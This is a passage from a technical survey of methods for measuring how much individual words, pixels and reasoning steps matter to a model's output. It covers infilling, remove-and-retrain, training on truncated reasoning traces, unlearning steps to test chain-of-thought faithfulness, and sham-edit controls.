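They credit Zintgraf and colleagues with a 2017 version that handled one patch at a time. On 1,971 images, the most realistic fills produced importance maps that extended least outside the labelled object. This is indirect evidence that the maps are accurate, since a classifier may actually use the background.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied the same formula to words. They used BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. One of their classifiers gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, which made the comma seem to contribute to the positive prediction. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977, and replacing it with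 "not" gave 0.457. BERT gave "not" a weight of only 0.002, however, so it barely affected the average. Over 500 sentences, the average score of neutral words was 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

### Why predictable words score near zero

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) raises the main objection, which is that BERT often puts the original word back. Across three datasets, its best guess was the original word 49 to 65 percent of the time. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The original sentence then accounts for almost all of the average over BERT's replacements, so "hot" scores near zero however much the classifier relies on it. When Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer three times, the scores of words this predictable stayed near zero.

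In four tests, they found no evidence that the method was better than deleting the word. Kim and colleagues' comparison had favoured the method, but their test also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. When the test deleted words instead, plain deletion did best. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) also found that averaging over replacements often lowered classifiers' accuracy by over 10 points more than the best way of removing words did. Excluding the original word doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining candidates may all be implausible.

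Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so there was little damage for realistic replacements to prevent. Deleting about half the words at once lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Replacing those words using BERT gave slightly but consistently better results in tests that retrained the classifier, but it didn't bring the scores closer to human judgments. Since deleting one reasoning step also rarely changes the answer, infilling may be most useful when researchers remove many steps together.

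### From words to reasoning steps

In the earlier notation, B is the text before the step s, and L is the later text. The infilled version of importance is:

Importance = F(B, s, L) − Σ p(s′ | B, L) · F(B, s′, L)

A reasoning model writes from left to right, so it can't sample directly from p(s′ | B, L), but Bayes' theorem splits this into two parts that the model can supply:

p(s′ | B, L) ∝ p(s′ | B) · p(L | B, s′)

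The first part is how likely the model is to write the replacement, and the second is how likely it is to write the later text after it. The procedure is:

1. Keep the text before the step, and have the model write the next step many times.
2. Attach the original later text to each candidate, and have the model compute that text's probability.
3. Divide each probability by their total to get weights that sum to one. Steps the model often writes already appear more often among the candidates, so they need no extra weight.
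4. Force an answer after each completed trace, and take the weighted average of the answer rates.

This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, but it generates far fewer tokens than forward resampling. With 100 candidates for each of 150 steps, at 29 tokens per step, the model generates about 435,000 tokens instead of 33 million. It must still read the later text once per candidate, but it can process those tokens in parallel.

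The result is only approximate. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that exact sampling of this kind requires totals that are #P-hard to compute, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Using more candidates improves the approximation, but the number needed can be enormous.

### Three candidates for one line

Take the trace for 17 × 24 + 9, and suppose the only later line is "Adding 9 to that gives the total." The model has three candidates for line 2, the first of which is the original (all the numbers are invented):

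| Candidate | How often the model writes it | Chance of the later line | Product | Weight | Answers of 417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 24 = 408" | 80% | 10% | 0.080 | 83.3% | 95% |
| "17 × 24 = 398" | 15% | 10% | 0.015 | 15.6% | 5% |
| "It's roughly 400" | 5% | 2% | 0.001 | 1.0% | 35% |

The weighted average is 80.3 percent. With the original line, the model answers 417 in 95 percent of runs, so the importance is 14.7 points.

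Now suppose the later line is "408 + 9 = 417" instead:

| Candidate | How often the model writes it | Chance of the later line | Product | Weight | Answers of 417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 24 = 408" | 80% | 60% | 0.48 | 99.86% | 98% |
| "17 × 24 = 398" | 15% | 0.1% | 0.00015 | 0.03% | 70% |
| "It's roughly 400" | 5% | 1% | 0.0005 | 0.10% | 96% |

The importance is now about 0.01 points. To see why, it helps to compare three ways of choosing the replacement:

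| Later line | Ignoring the later line | Weighted by fit | Weighted by fit, original excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adding 9 to that gives the total" | 16.5 points | 14.7 points | 88.1 points |
| "408 + 9 = 417" | 4.3 points | 0.01 points | 8.0 points |

The effect falls from 16.5 to 4.3 points because the later line now contains the answer, so line 2 has less direct effect. Infilling causes only the further fall to 0.01. The later line quotes 408, so almost every replacement that fits it restores 408. As in the "hot air balloons" problem, the more closely the later text depends on a step, the more likely the infill is to restore that step. The method therefore tends to underestimate the steps that the rest of the trace builds on.

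Excluding the original creates the opposite problem. The weights of the other two candidates still add up to 100 percent, even though "408 + 9 = 417" would follow either of them at most 1 percent of the time. Some of the 8 points may therefore come from the contradiction between the replacement and the next line. The weights only compare candidates with each other, so researchers also need to check whether even the best candidate fits the next line well, for example by comparing that line's surprisal after the replacement and after the original.

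### When one candidate takes all the weight

Real traces have much more later text, which makes the weights more extreme. Suppose 2,000 tokens follow the step, and their average log-probability is 0.01 higher under one candidate than under the next best. The difference adds up to 20, so the first candidate gets e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much weight. If the original step is among the candidates, it will often get the most weight, because the model wrote the later text after it.

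A standard way to measure this is the effective number of candidates:

Effective number = 1 / Σ (weight)²

If one of 100 candidates has 90 percent of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective number of candidates is about 1.2, so the researcher is relying on roughly one sample. Scoring only the next few steps would spread the weight more evenly, but it could also admit replacements that contradict later steps.

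### Infilling with a second model

A second model trained to fill gaps can read the later text before it writes, so it doesn't waste samples on steps that obviously don't fit. Published work on infilling reasoning mostly aims to improve training data or repair mistakes. No study seems to use it to measure the importance of steps in a reasoning trace, so how well it would work for that is mostly guesswork.

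In *MathFimer*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) borrowed a technique from code completion that puts the later text ahead of the gap in the model's input. They made three examples from each of about 853,000 worked solutions by hiding a randomly chosen step, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting 2.5 million examples. They used the model to add steps to other solutions. When a solution was already detailed, the model tended to write something very similar to the next step, so they discarded any output whose similarity to that step was above 0.8. In an importance measurement, such copying would be another way to restore the missing result.

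*Mind the Gap* (2025) trained a similar model on solutions with one to three steps removed. A second model scored the filled-in steps on a scale from 0 to 1. On one large dataset, 2.1 percent of the trained model's steps scored below 0.1, compared with 13.1 percent for a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters and 14.8 percent for one with 72 billion. Specialized training therefore seems to matter more than size.

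But measuring importance requires candidates that include bad steps, such as "17 × 24 = 398", as often as the original model would write them. An infiller trained on correct solutions will probably make too few mistakes, which makes the original step look less important than it was. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) favours correct steps even more strongly because it fills gaps between verified steps and uses a formal checker in training.

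Importance scores can also depend heavily on the model that fills the gap. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their infiller, BERT, on movie reviews, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier hadn't changed. The new scores were more sensible. The infiller's style could similarly affect scores for reasoning traces, although Macar and colleagues' comparison of inserted sentences gave mixed evidence about how much text from another source disturbs a model.

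Researchers could correct for some of this by using the second model only to suggest candidates. If q(s′) is the probability that it gave a candidate, the corrected weight is:

Weight ∝ p(s′ | B) · p(L | B, s′) / q(s′)

Both probabilities in the numerator come from the original model, so a candidate gets little weight if the second model gives it a high probability but the original would rarely write it. The correction can't recover steps that the second model never generates, and the weights may still be concentrated on one candidate.

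A diffusion language model might be able to fill gaps in its own reasoning without a second model, because it starts from a masked text and fills it in gradually, using the context on both sides. *Towards Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scores how much individual tokens guide the reasoning of such models, but does so to improve their training. The length of the gap has to be set in advance, as *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) explains. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) finds that this length affects whether the infill is correct, and adds a small component that predicts a suitable one from the surrounding text. Using the original step's length would be simpler, but it would give the model a hint about what was there. For example, a gap just long enough for "17 × 24 = 408" leaves no room for a longer calculation.

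## Retraining on inputs with parts removed

Resampling and infilling produce edited traces that look like something the model might have written. Researchers can instead train the model on inputs with parts missing until such inputs are no longer unusual for it. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers have argued since 2018 about how much they can learn about the original model from a retrained one.

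### Remove and retrain

Many methods score the pixels of a photo by how much they matter to a classifier's answer. Researchers used to test such a method by blanking out the highest-scoring pixels and checking how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy might fall only because the altered photos are unlike those the classifier was trained on. Their alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

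1. Train a classifier on the original photos. Use the method under test to score every pixel of every photo, in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each photo, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Make separate versions of the data with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of pixels replaced.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on each version, five times over.
4. Measure their accuracy on the test photos from the same version. The further it falls, the better the method was at finding informative pixels.
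5. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels, as a baseline.

On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photos, the original classifier classified 76.68 percent of photos correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on photos with 90 percent of pixels replaced reached 63.53 percent. If we use the retrained accuracy as the natural baseline c in the earlier formula, the drop of 76.2 points consists of 13.2 points of lost information and 63.0 points of bias.

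Retraining also changed which methods looked good. Three popular methods based on gradients seemed to work when the classifier wasn't retrained, but after retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. Two methods that combine the scores from many noisy copies of a photo did far better than random. The full study took a lot of computation, with five classifiers trained on each of 540 altered datasets. ROAR also evaluates a scoring method over a whole dataset, so it can't show how much one part of one input mattered.

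### The retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier they test is not the one the scores describe. But they argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information.

The researchers' own artificial example shows why this reply is incomplete. Each input consists of 16 numbers. Four contain a signal about the label, and all 16 contain the same random noise in different amounts. The researchers removed the 12 numbers without the signal first, following the worst possible ranking of importance. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until they began removing the numbers with the signal. They conclude that the test gives the right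 result with retraining and a misleading one without it.

But the original model probably relied on the 12 numbers, because it could use them to cancel the noise. Suppose an input has only three numbers, s + n, s − n and n, where s is the signal and n the noise. If the original model recovers s by subtracting the third number from the first, it is left with s + n when the third number is removed, and makes mistakes. A retrained model can average the first two numbers to get s. The test without retraining shows that the original model needed the third number, even though retraining shows that the label can be predicted without it.

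The same thing could happen with a reasoning trace. The original model might take the 408 in its final calculation from line 2, while a model retrained on traces without line 2 might learn to take it from a later check.

Redundancy makes this worse. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) consider two images from different classes that differ noticeably in only two pixels. A retrained model can tell them apart as long as either pixel remains, so accuracy falls only after both are gone. Methods therefore get the same result whichever of the two pixels they rank highest. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing parts in increasing amounts and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy, which can reveal a redundant group but not how important each member is.

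Park and colleagues add that the result depends on how researchers represent the data. If they rotate the coordinates so that the whole difference lies along one axis, removing a single value is enough to eliminate it. Similarly, the result for reasoning traces could depend on whether researchers divide them into sentences or paragraphs.

### The shape of the gap can reveal the answer

If a method correctly marks the pixels that make up a bird, blanking them out leaves a bird-shaped hole. A retrained classifier can learn to recognise the hole. Its accuracy then stays high, which wrongly suggests that the method missed the important pixels.

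Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, estimated that the pattern of removed pixels contained almost as much information about the class as the whole altered photo did. Their replacement for ROAR, called ROAD, fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to make the gap's outline harder to see.

The number or length of the gaps in a trace could leak information in the same way. Suppose researchers replace with dots every step that contains the final answer, and easy problems have many such steps. A retrained model could then learn to predict from the number of dotted lines whether a problem is easy.

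Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X as a different solution in 2021. As Park and colleagues describe it, researchers train one evaluation model on photos with a random half of the pixels hidden, then use it to test every explanation. Because the training gaps are random, the model cannot learn to associate their shapes with particular classes. Hase and colleagues object that the evaluation model is still separate from the one that does the task. Removing a feature may therefore change one model's output but not the other's.

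### Blurring an explanation can improve its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested whether a better ROAR score means that an explanation contains more information about the model. They took ordinary maps of pixel importance and blurred them, without using the model or the photo. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, this can't add information:

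I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. X is the photo, Z stands for the classifier and the scoring method, A is the original map, and Ã is the blurred one.

Blurring nevertheless improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and a second way of smoothing the maps improved it in 74. For ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76.

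A small example shows how this is possible. Each input is two random bits, and the label always equals the first. Depending on the model, an explanation marks either the first or the second bit as important, each half the time. If researchers set the marked bit to zero and retrain, the new model can be right 75 percent of the time. If they first process the explanations so that they all mark the first bit, the new model can do no better than chance. The ROAR score therefore improves, although the explanations no longer contain any information about the model.

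Blurring helps with photos because it makes the removed regions more compact. Retraining on bird photos with a random half of the pixels removed gave 71 percent accuracy, but removing a random rectangle of the same area gave 28 percent. Scattered gaps are easy to fill from neighbouring pixels, whereas a missing rectangle may contain the whole bird. Song and colleagues tested only images and warn that text may behave differently. Experiments on reasoning traces suggest that it does, since scattered gaps there often do more harm than a single long one.

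### What a drop means when the model stays fixed

Hase and colleagues question the original reason for retraining. They argue that if a researcher replaces some words in an input to a trained model and the model's confidence falls, the replacement is the only cause of the fall. The model might have reacted differently if it had been trained on such inputs, but it would then have been a different model.

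They argue that the main problem is how people interpret the score. People expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on an unfamiliar input, the model's output depends heavily on things nobody meant to measure, such as its random starting weights.

Suppose we train a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then score a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token and subtracting the new prediction from the original. The mask never occurred in training, so the model's prediction for it depends mostly on its random initialization. Two models trained on the same data could therefore give the same word quite different scores. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what their audience expects.

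This argument is better than the one about two causes and is compatible with the definition of bias used here. It also leads to a simple check, which is to compare models that differ only in their random seed. If they react very differently to the same gap, the reaction probably reflects little that they learned.

To find out which replacements disturb a model least, Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of words at random from two text-classification datasets and used ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each. They removed the same words for every replacement method, so differences in accuracy came from the method. The two best methods were blocking attention to the words and replacing them with mask tokens. Accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deleting the words and closing the gap than with blocking attention, and up to 10.5 points lower with zeros than with mask tokens.

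Blocking attention to a step differs from deleting it only in the position numbers of later tokens, but that difference can affect the step's score. Most reasoning models, unlike BERT and RoBERTa, were not pretrained on text with mask tokens, so masking a step would probably disrupt them more.

Training made a much larger difference than the choice of replacement. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example, with the same label but only a random 5 to 50 percent of the words. This lowered accuracy on intact inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on inputs with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacement methods they retested almost disappeared.

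The importance scores changed too. For ordinary models on one dataset, a random search could find a few words that kept the model's confidence as high as the full text did. For models trained with missing words, the best subsets it found lowered confidence by about 15 points. The ordinary models were therefore probably confident on those few words because they had never been trained on such inputs. On another dataset, the largest drop in confidence the search could cause by removing words shrank from 56 to 32 points. Some of that change may reflect a real difference in the models rather than a correction to the measurement, because training with missing words also teaches a model to make better use of the words that remain.

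Unlike ROAR and EVAL-X, this method uses one model for both the task and the measurement, and it can score individual inputs. Vafa and colleagues independently developed an equivalent procedure. F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, also fine-tunes on random removals, so that the training doesn't depend on the explanation being tested. The results of all these methods describe the model after the extra training. The methods are therefore useful to developers who can build the gaps into training from the start, but less useful to someone investigating a model already in use.

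For a reasoning model, the closest equivalent would be to remove random steps from its own traces and train it to give the right answer from the steps that remain. The model should be trained only on the answer, because if it also learned to imitate the incomplete traces, it might start to write worse ones.

### Training on damaged traces

Most experiments that train reasoning models on edited traces teach the model to write such traces, because they aim to find out which examples make good training data. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which didn't normally write long traces, on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They deleted, replaced or shuffled a third, two thirds or all of the steps, but didn't change the written-up solution after each trace. The replacement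 steps came from other traces.

The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, and average response length on one of them, the AIME competition of 2024.

| Change to the training traces | Share of steps | Accuracy | Tokens per response on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.3% | 13,088 |
| Deleted | 33% | 62.3% | 11,889 |
| Deleted | 67% | 53.5% | 6,798 |
| Deleted | 100% | 49.5% | 620 |
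| Replaced | 33% | 63.7% | 12,858 |
| Replaced | 67% | 52.0% | 12,864 |
| Replaced | 100% | 44.5% | 5,304 |
| Shuffled | 33% | 62.3% | 13,451 |
| Shuffled | 67% | 57.2% | 16,221 |
| Shuffled | 100% | 56.1% | 18,054 |

Before any fine-tuning, the model's four scores averaged 54.2 percent, although the paper gives the average as 56.7. Training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted or replaced therefore did not help, while training on shuffled traces still helped slightly.

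Changes to the content of the steps did less harm. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers gave 63.1 percent accuracy, and training on traces with half their digits randomised gave 64.2 percent. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters more than its content. The heavier changes to structure support this, but changing the structure of a third of the steps gave about the same results as changing content. Content also matters when enough of it is changed, since randomising every digit reduced accuracy to 2.7 percent. Removing 20 percent of words such as "wait" gave a lower score than removing all of them, which suggests that differences of a point or more can be noise.

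Models trained on traces with steps deleted wrote shorter traces themselves, and Li, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could have lowered the models' accuracy. Deleting every step leaves only a short solution with no gaps, and the model trained this way answered AIME problems in about 620 tokens. Training on ordinary short solutions also lowered the model's score on one set of problems from 84.8 to 70.4 percent. The result for full deletion is therefore weak evidence about the effect of gaps.

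The other two edits are more informative. Replacing two thirds of the steps barely changed the length of AIME responses, and shuffling the steps made them longer, but accuracy fell with both edits. The models had learned to write incoherent traces. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92 percent of responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on replaced steps sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a Case 1.

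### Cutting out the middle

Which steps are removed seems to matter as much as how many. In *EPiC*, Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025) kept only the first and last quarters of each training trace. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on two collections of traces and compared this method with other ways of keeping half the steps. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

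| Part of each trace kept | OpenR1Math traces: MATH500 | OpenR1Math traces: AIME | GeneralThought traces: MATH500 | GeneralThought traces: AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 90.2% | 46.7% | 87.0% | 26.7% |
| First and last quarters | 90.2% | 40.0% | 86.0% | 20.0% |
| First half | 89.6% | 33.3% | 85.8% | 26.7% |
| Last half | 84.6% | 33.3% | 75.4% | 13.3% |
| Random half | 88.0% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
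| No fine-tuning | 82.6% | 3.3% | 82.6% | 3.3% |

Jia and colleagues describe the method as lossless on MATH500, where it cut training time by about a third. On AIME, models trained this way solved two fewer of the 30 problems with each collection, which could easily be chance. Training on a random half of the steps in the GeneralThought traces made the model much worse than no fine-tuning, even though this kept as many steps as the other methods. Random deletion leaves dozens of joins in a trace, whereas keeping the two ends leaves only one. The joins may therefore cause much of the damage, although random deletion also removes some of the opening and the conclusion.

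Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, made a smaller cut. They kept the first and last 100 or 200 steps of each trace, depending on the dataset, which removed about 20 percent of all tokens. They left shorter traces whole. The table shows average accuracy on AIME, a set of science questions and a set of mathematics problems.

| Model and training data | Full traces | Middle removed | Same number of steps kept at random |
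|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, s1K | 73.5% | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, s1K | 63.9% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts3 | 65.8% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenThoughts3 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 57.5% |

The gains from removing the middle are small, and in three of the four cases they come mostly from AIME. The evidence that removing it did no harm is stronger than the evidence that it helped. Random removal was worse than full traces every time, which agrees with Jia and colleagues' results.

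To see what the cut removes, Hwang and colleagues had three language models label samples of steps. In the s1K traces, 54 percent of the middle steps were deductions and 14 percent were backtracking. Planning was most common at the start and conclusions at the end. They suggest that much of the middle consists of attempts the model later abandons, but note that the labels can't show whether a given step was redundant.

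The benefit also depended on the model being trained. With the small s1K dataset, trimming helped only models that already scored above roughly 60 to 65 percent on tests of general knowledge. Weaker models apparently couldn't infer what was missing. So a step can be unnecessary for training one model but necessary for training another.

### Learning from a step and using it

These experiments measure which steps help a model learn, not which steps a trained model uses to reach its answer, so they do not show that the middle of a trace is unimportant.

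A step can teach a model little and still be important to its answer, or the reverse. A model that can already multiply learns almost nothing from a training trace that contains "17 × 24 = 408", but when it solves the problem itself, its next line may depend entirely on having written 408. Conversely, a training trace might end with a check that never affected its answer, but a model trained on it could learn to check its work and catch real mistakes in other problems.

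An experiment by Hwang and colleagues separates training on reasoning steps from having them in the input. During reinforcement learning, they let a small Qwen model write complete traces but excluded the middle 20 percent of each trace from the weight updates. Average accuracy rose from 51.2 to 52.4 percent. The model still had the middle steps in its input whenever it wrote an answer, so the experiment didn't test whether it needed them.

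The models that Jia and colleagues trained on half-length traces, with the middle removed, also wrote traces of nearly normal length. On MATH500, their responses averaged 3,109 tokens, compared with 3,214 after training on full traces, so they still wrote something in the middle when they solved a problem. In another test, the researchers replaced the middle half of each training trace with random sentences from Wikipedia, keeping only words such as "wait". Accuracy on MATH500 after this training was still 89.4 percent. This suggests that a model may need to learn little from the middle of a trace, but it doesn't show that the model could solve problems just as well with Wikipedia text in the middle of its own reasoning.

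Hwang and colleagues do offer some evidence about which parts of a trace the model uses. They deleted parts of 100 existing traces without retraining, and the final answers changed least when the deleted part came from the middle. But they compared the wording of the answers, not their accuracy. They also deleted the parts only at test time, so the earlier problem with redundancy still applies.

Retraining on edited traces therefore shows how well a model can learn without the removed steps. Training on inputs with random gaps, as Hase and colleagues did, comes closer to showing how much a model uses a step, because researchers can then remove that step from the new model's input without making the input unfamiliar. The result still applies only to the new model, which may have learned to depend less on any single step.

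### Unlearning a step

Editing a trace leaves the model's weights alone, so a model that loses a fact from its text may still recall it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, take the opposite approach and remove the content of a step from the weights:

1. Have the model write its reasoning and answer a multiple-choice question. Split the reasoning into sentences.
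2. Take one sentence and train the model for five rounds to make its content words less probable. Change only one set of matrices in the MLP layers, and penalise changes to the model's predictions on sentences from other questions.
3. Ask the altered model the original question, without letting it reason first.
4. Restore the weights and repeat with the next sentence. If removing any sentence changes the answer, count the reasoning as faithful.

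They ran this on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with inserting a mistake into the text. The table gives the range across the models.

| Questions | Answer changed after unlearning | Answer changed after an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 39–64% | 16–32% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 44–69% | 18–46% |
| Sports | 29–65% | 30–65% |
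| Questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA) | 22–71% | 30–50% |

Unlearning changed more answers than editing the text did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Tutek and colleagues conclude that text edits may underestimate how faithful reasoning is, because the model can reconstruct what the edit removed.

That is plausible, but unlearning can also change answers by damaging the model. Two checks measured such damage. Scores on a broad exam fell by at most 0.3 points, so general ability was nearly unchanged. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, unlearning a single sentence changed between 0.5 and 5.2 percent of answers, depending on the model. The reasoning had about five sentences, and it counted as faithful if unlearning any one of them changed the answer. At 5.2 percent per sentence, unrelated damage alone would change the answer in about 23 percent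 of cases if the changes were independent. The model with that rate changed its answer in 45 percent of cases, so damage could explain a large part of the result. At 0.5 percent per sentence, damage would change the answer in 2.5 percent of cases, compared with an observed 39 percent.

Damage rates were highest on the sports questions, many of which draw on the same knowledge. Some of those changes may therefore have been correct consequences of forgetting a fact.

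The unlearning was also only partial, reducing the probability of the target sentence by 19 to 72 percent, depending on the model and the questions. The correlation between stronger unlearning and more changed answers was 0.935. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful, but stronger unlearning would also change more answers if it did more damage to the model.

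The reasoning that the altered models wrote is better evidence. When unlearning changed a model's answer both with and without reasoning, the new reasoning supported a different answer in 67 to 94 percent of cases, as judged by a language model that compared the old and new reasoning. Unlearning therefore often changed how the model explained the question as well as which letter it chose. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer correlated only weakly with the unlearning scores (0.15).

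This method measures whether the model's answer depends on the knowledge stated in a step, not whether the model read the step while answering. The altered model answers without any reasoning, so Tutek and colleagues include only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without it. This excludes the cases where reasoning affects the answer most. They also chose factual questions because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. A line such as "17 × 24 = 408" would be a poor target, since the model computes the product as needed, and unlearning that computation could damage its multiplication in general.

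## Checking whether the edit itself caused the effect

When Tutek and colleagues made a model unlearn a sentence, they also tested whether this changed its answers to unrelated questions. Researchers who edit traces or activations can look for side effects too. The least demanding check is to run the model once over the edited text, and the most demanding is to repeat the experiment with a different kind of edit.

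### How probable is the text after the edit?

After deleting a step, researchers can record the surprisal of each token after the join and compare it with the same token's surprisal in the original trace. They should concentrate on the first few tokens, because an average over the whole trace, like the perplexity limit Nikankin and colleagues used, can hide one bad join. If one token's surprisal rises from 0.22 to 9.2, an average over 8 tokens rises by about 1.1, but an average over a trace of 4,208 tokens rises by only 0.002.

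Unedited traces also contain improbable transitions, so researchers can use them as a baseline. For each step in the model's unedited traces, they average the surprisal of the first 8 tokens, then count how many of these averages are lower than the average for the first 8 tokens after the edit. If they cut a trace short and force an answer, the relevant number is the probability that the model would have ended its reasoning there.

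High surprisal can come from the missing step itself as well as from an awkward join. Without line 2 of the pencil trace, the 408 in line 3 becomes improbable partly because the calculation is gone, which is the change the researcher intended. High surprisal on ordinary connecting words is better evidence of an awkward join. Even when surprisal is low, the measurement may be biased because the model may still copy the answer from a later line.

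If the model writes its own continuation, a rise in surprisal mostly means that its predictions have become less certain. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, measured this in 19 open models as they answered simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and the model continued from there. Depending on the model, average surprisal over the next 8 tokens was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than the average for the whole unaltered answer. But the word after "the" may be harder to predict than most, even in an unaltered answer, so the smallest increases may have little to do with the swap.

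### Doubt and length after the edit

If the model continues after an edit, researchers can also count how often it expresses doubt about the earlier text and measure how much it writes. Von Recum and colleagues found that expressed doubt rises sharply after most edits but falls after a paraphrase, so a change in either direction is a warning sign that the edit itself caused the effect. The right baseline is continuations of the unedited trace, restarted at the same point with the same settings.

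In one of Cetoli's examples, Gemma 4 31B answered a question about the capital of Australia with "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." The answer is right, so without this check the swap would seem to have had no effect, judging by the answer rate.

The check misses any repair that the model makes without writing about it. It also doesn't work with forced answers, which leave no continuation to examine.

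### Distance from natural activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether an edit pushes them outside their normal range. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this while studying how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They found that the model already represents its confidence at the line break after the answer, before the request for a rating. Their procedure was:

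1. Record the activations at that line break for 3,000 questions.
2. Compare the activations for pairs of questions, using their cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths. Treat the middle 90 percent of these values as the natural range.
3. Calculate the same two numbers for each altered activation and its original.
4. Make the same alteration one token later, where it shouldn't affect the rating.

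The strongest alteration Kumaran and colleagues checked, which added a large amount of a direction representing high or low confidence, gave cosine similarities of 0.992 to 0.994. This is below the natural range of 0.998 to 1.000, although they report that their alterations stayed within that range.

Comparing the line break with the next token is more useful. In one experiment, researchers corrupted the answer and then restored the original activation at one of these two positions. The corruption had shifted both activations about equally far, but restoring the line break recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The size of the shift alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. But if later tokens barely use the activations at the next token, even a badly distorted activation there would do no harm.

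A small distance is also weak evidence that an activation is natural. Activations for different questions nearly always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, so differences that change the model's confidence barely affect the measure. The mean in the ring example is unnatural but would pass this kind of check, because it is closer to every natural point than some of those points are to each other. A large distance doesn't prove harm either, as the examples of harmless divergence showed.

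Even a natural-looking edit can miss a step's contribution. When the researchers averaged the activations at the line break in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, the effect was no larger than when they did the same at the next token. But restoring the original activation at the line break after corrupting the trace recovered some confidence. They suggest that the trace contains the same information in many places, so the model doesn't need any one of them.

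### Sham edits

A sham edit makes the same kind of change to text that shouldn't affect the answer, much as a surgical trial might give some patients an incision without the operation. If the answer still changes, the editing itself is probably responsible.

Kumaran and colleagues used a sham control when they swapped activations between questions. Swapping in an activation from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence in a high-confidence answer. For the sham, they took the activation from another high-confidence question, which also introduced foreign content but had less effect on the confidence rating. They used the same recipient questions for both swaps and matched the donors by length.

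*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes objects from images to see whether a model's output changes. It compares this with a sham edit, in which the same image editor is told to preserve the image's content. When the model reasoned before answering, removing an object shifted its output by 0.138 on average, 0.060 more than the sham did. The paper concludes that editing artefacts alone don't explain the result. That seems right, but by these figures the sham still shifted the output by 0.078, more than half as much as removing an object did.

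Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, studied questions that a model had answered wrongly from retrieved passages. Adding missing evidence or deleting irrelevant passages sometimes corrected the answer, but these edits also changed the length of the input. Du therefore compared them with sham edits, which inserted unrelated text of the same length in the same positions. Adding evidence corrected 22.3 percentage points more of the answers than its sham did, and deleting irrelevant passages corrected 10.1 points more.

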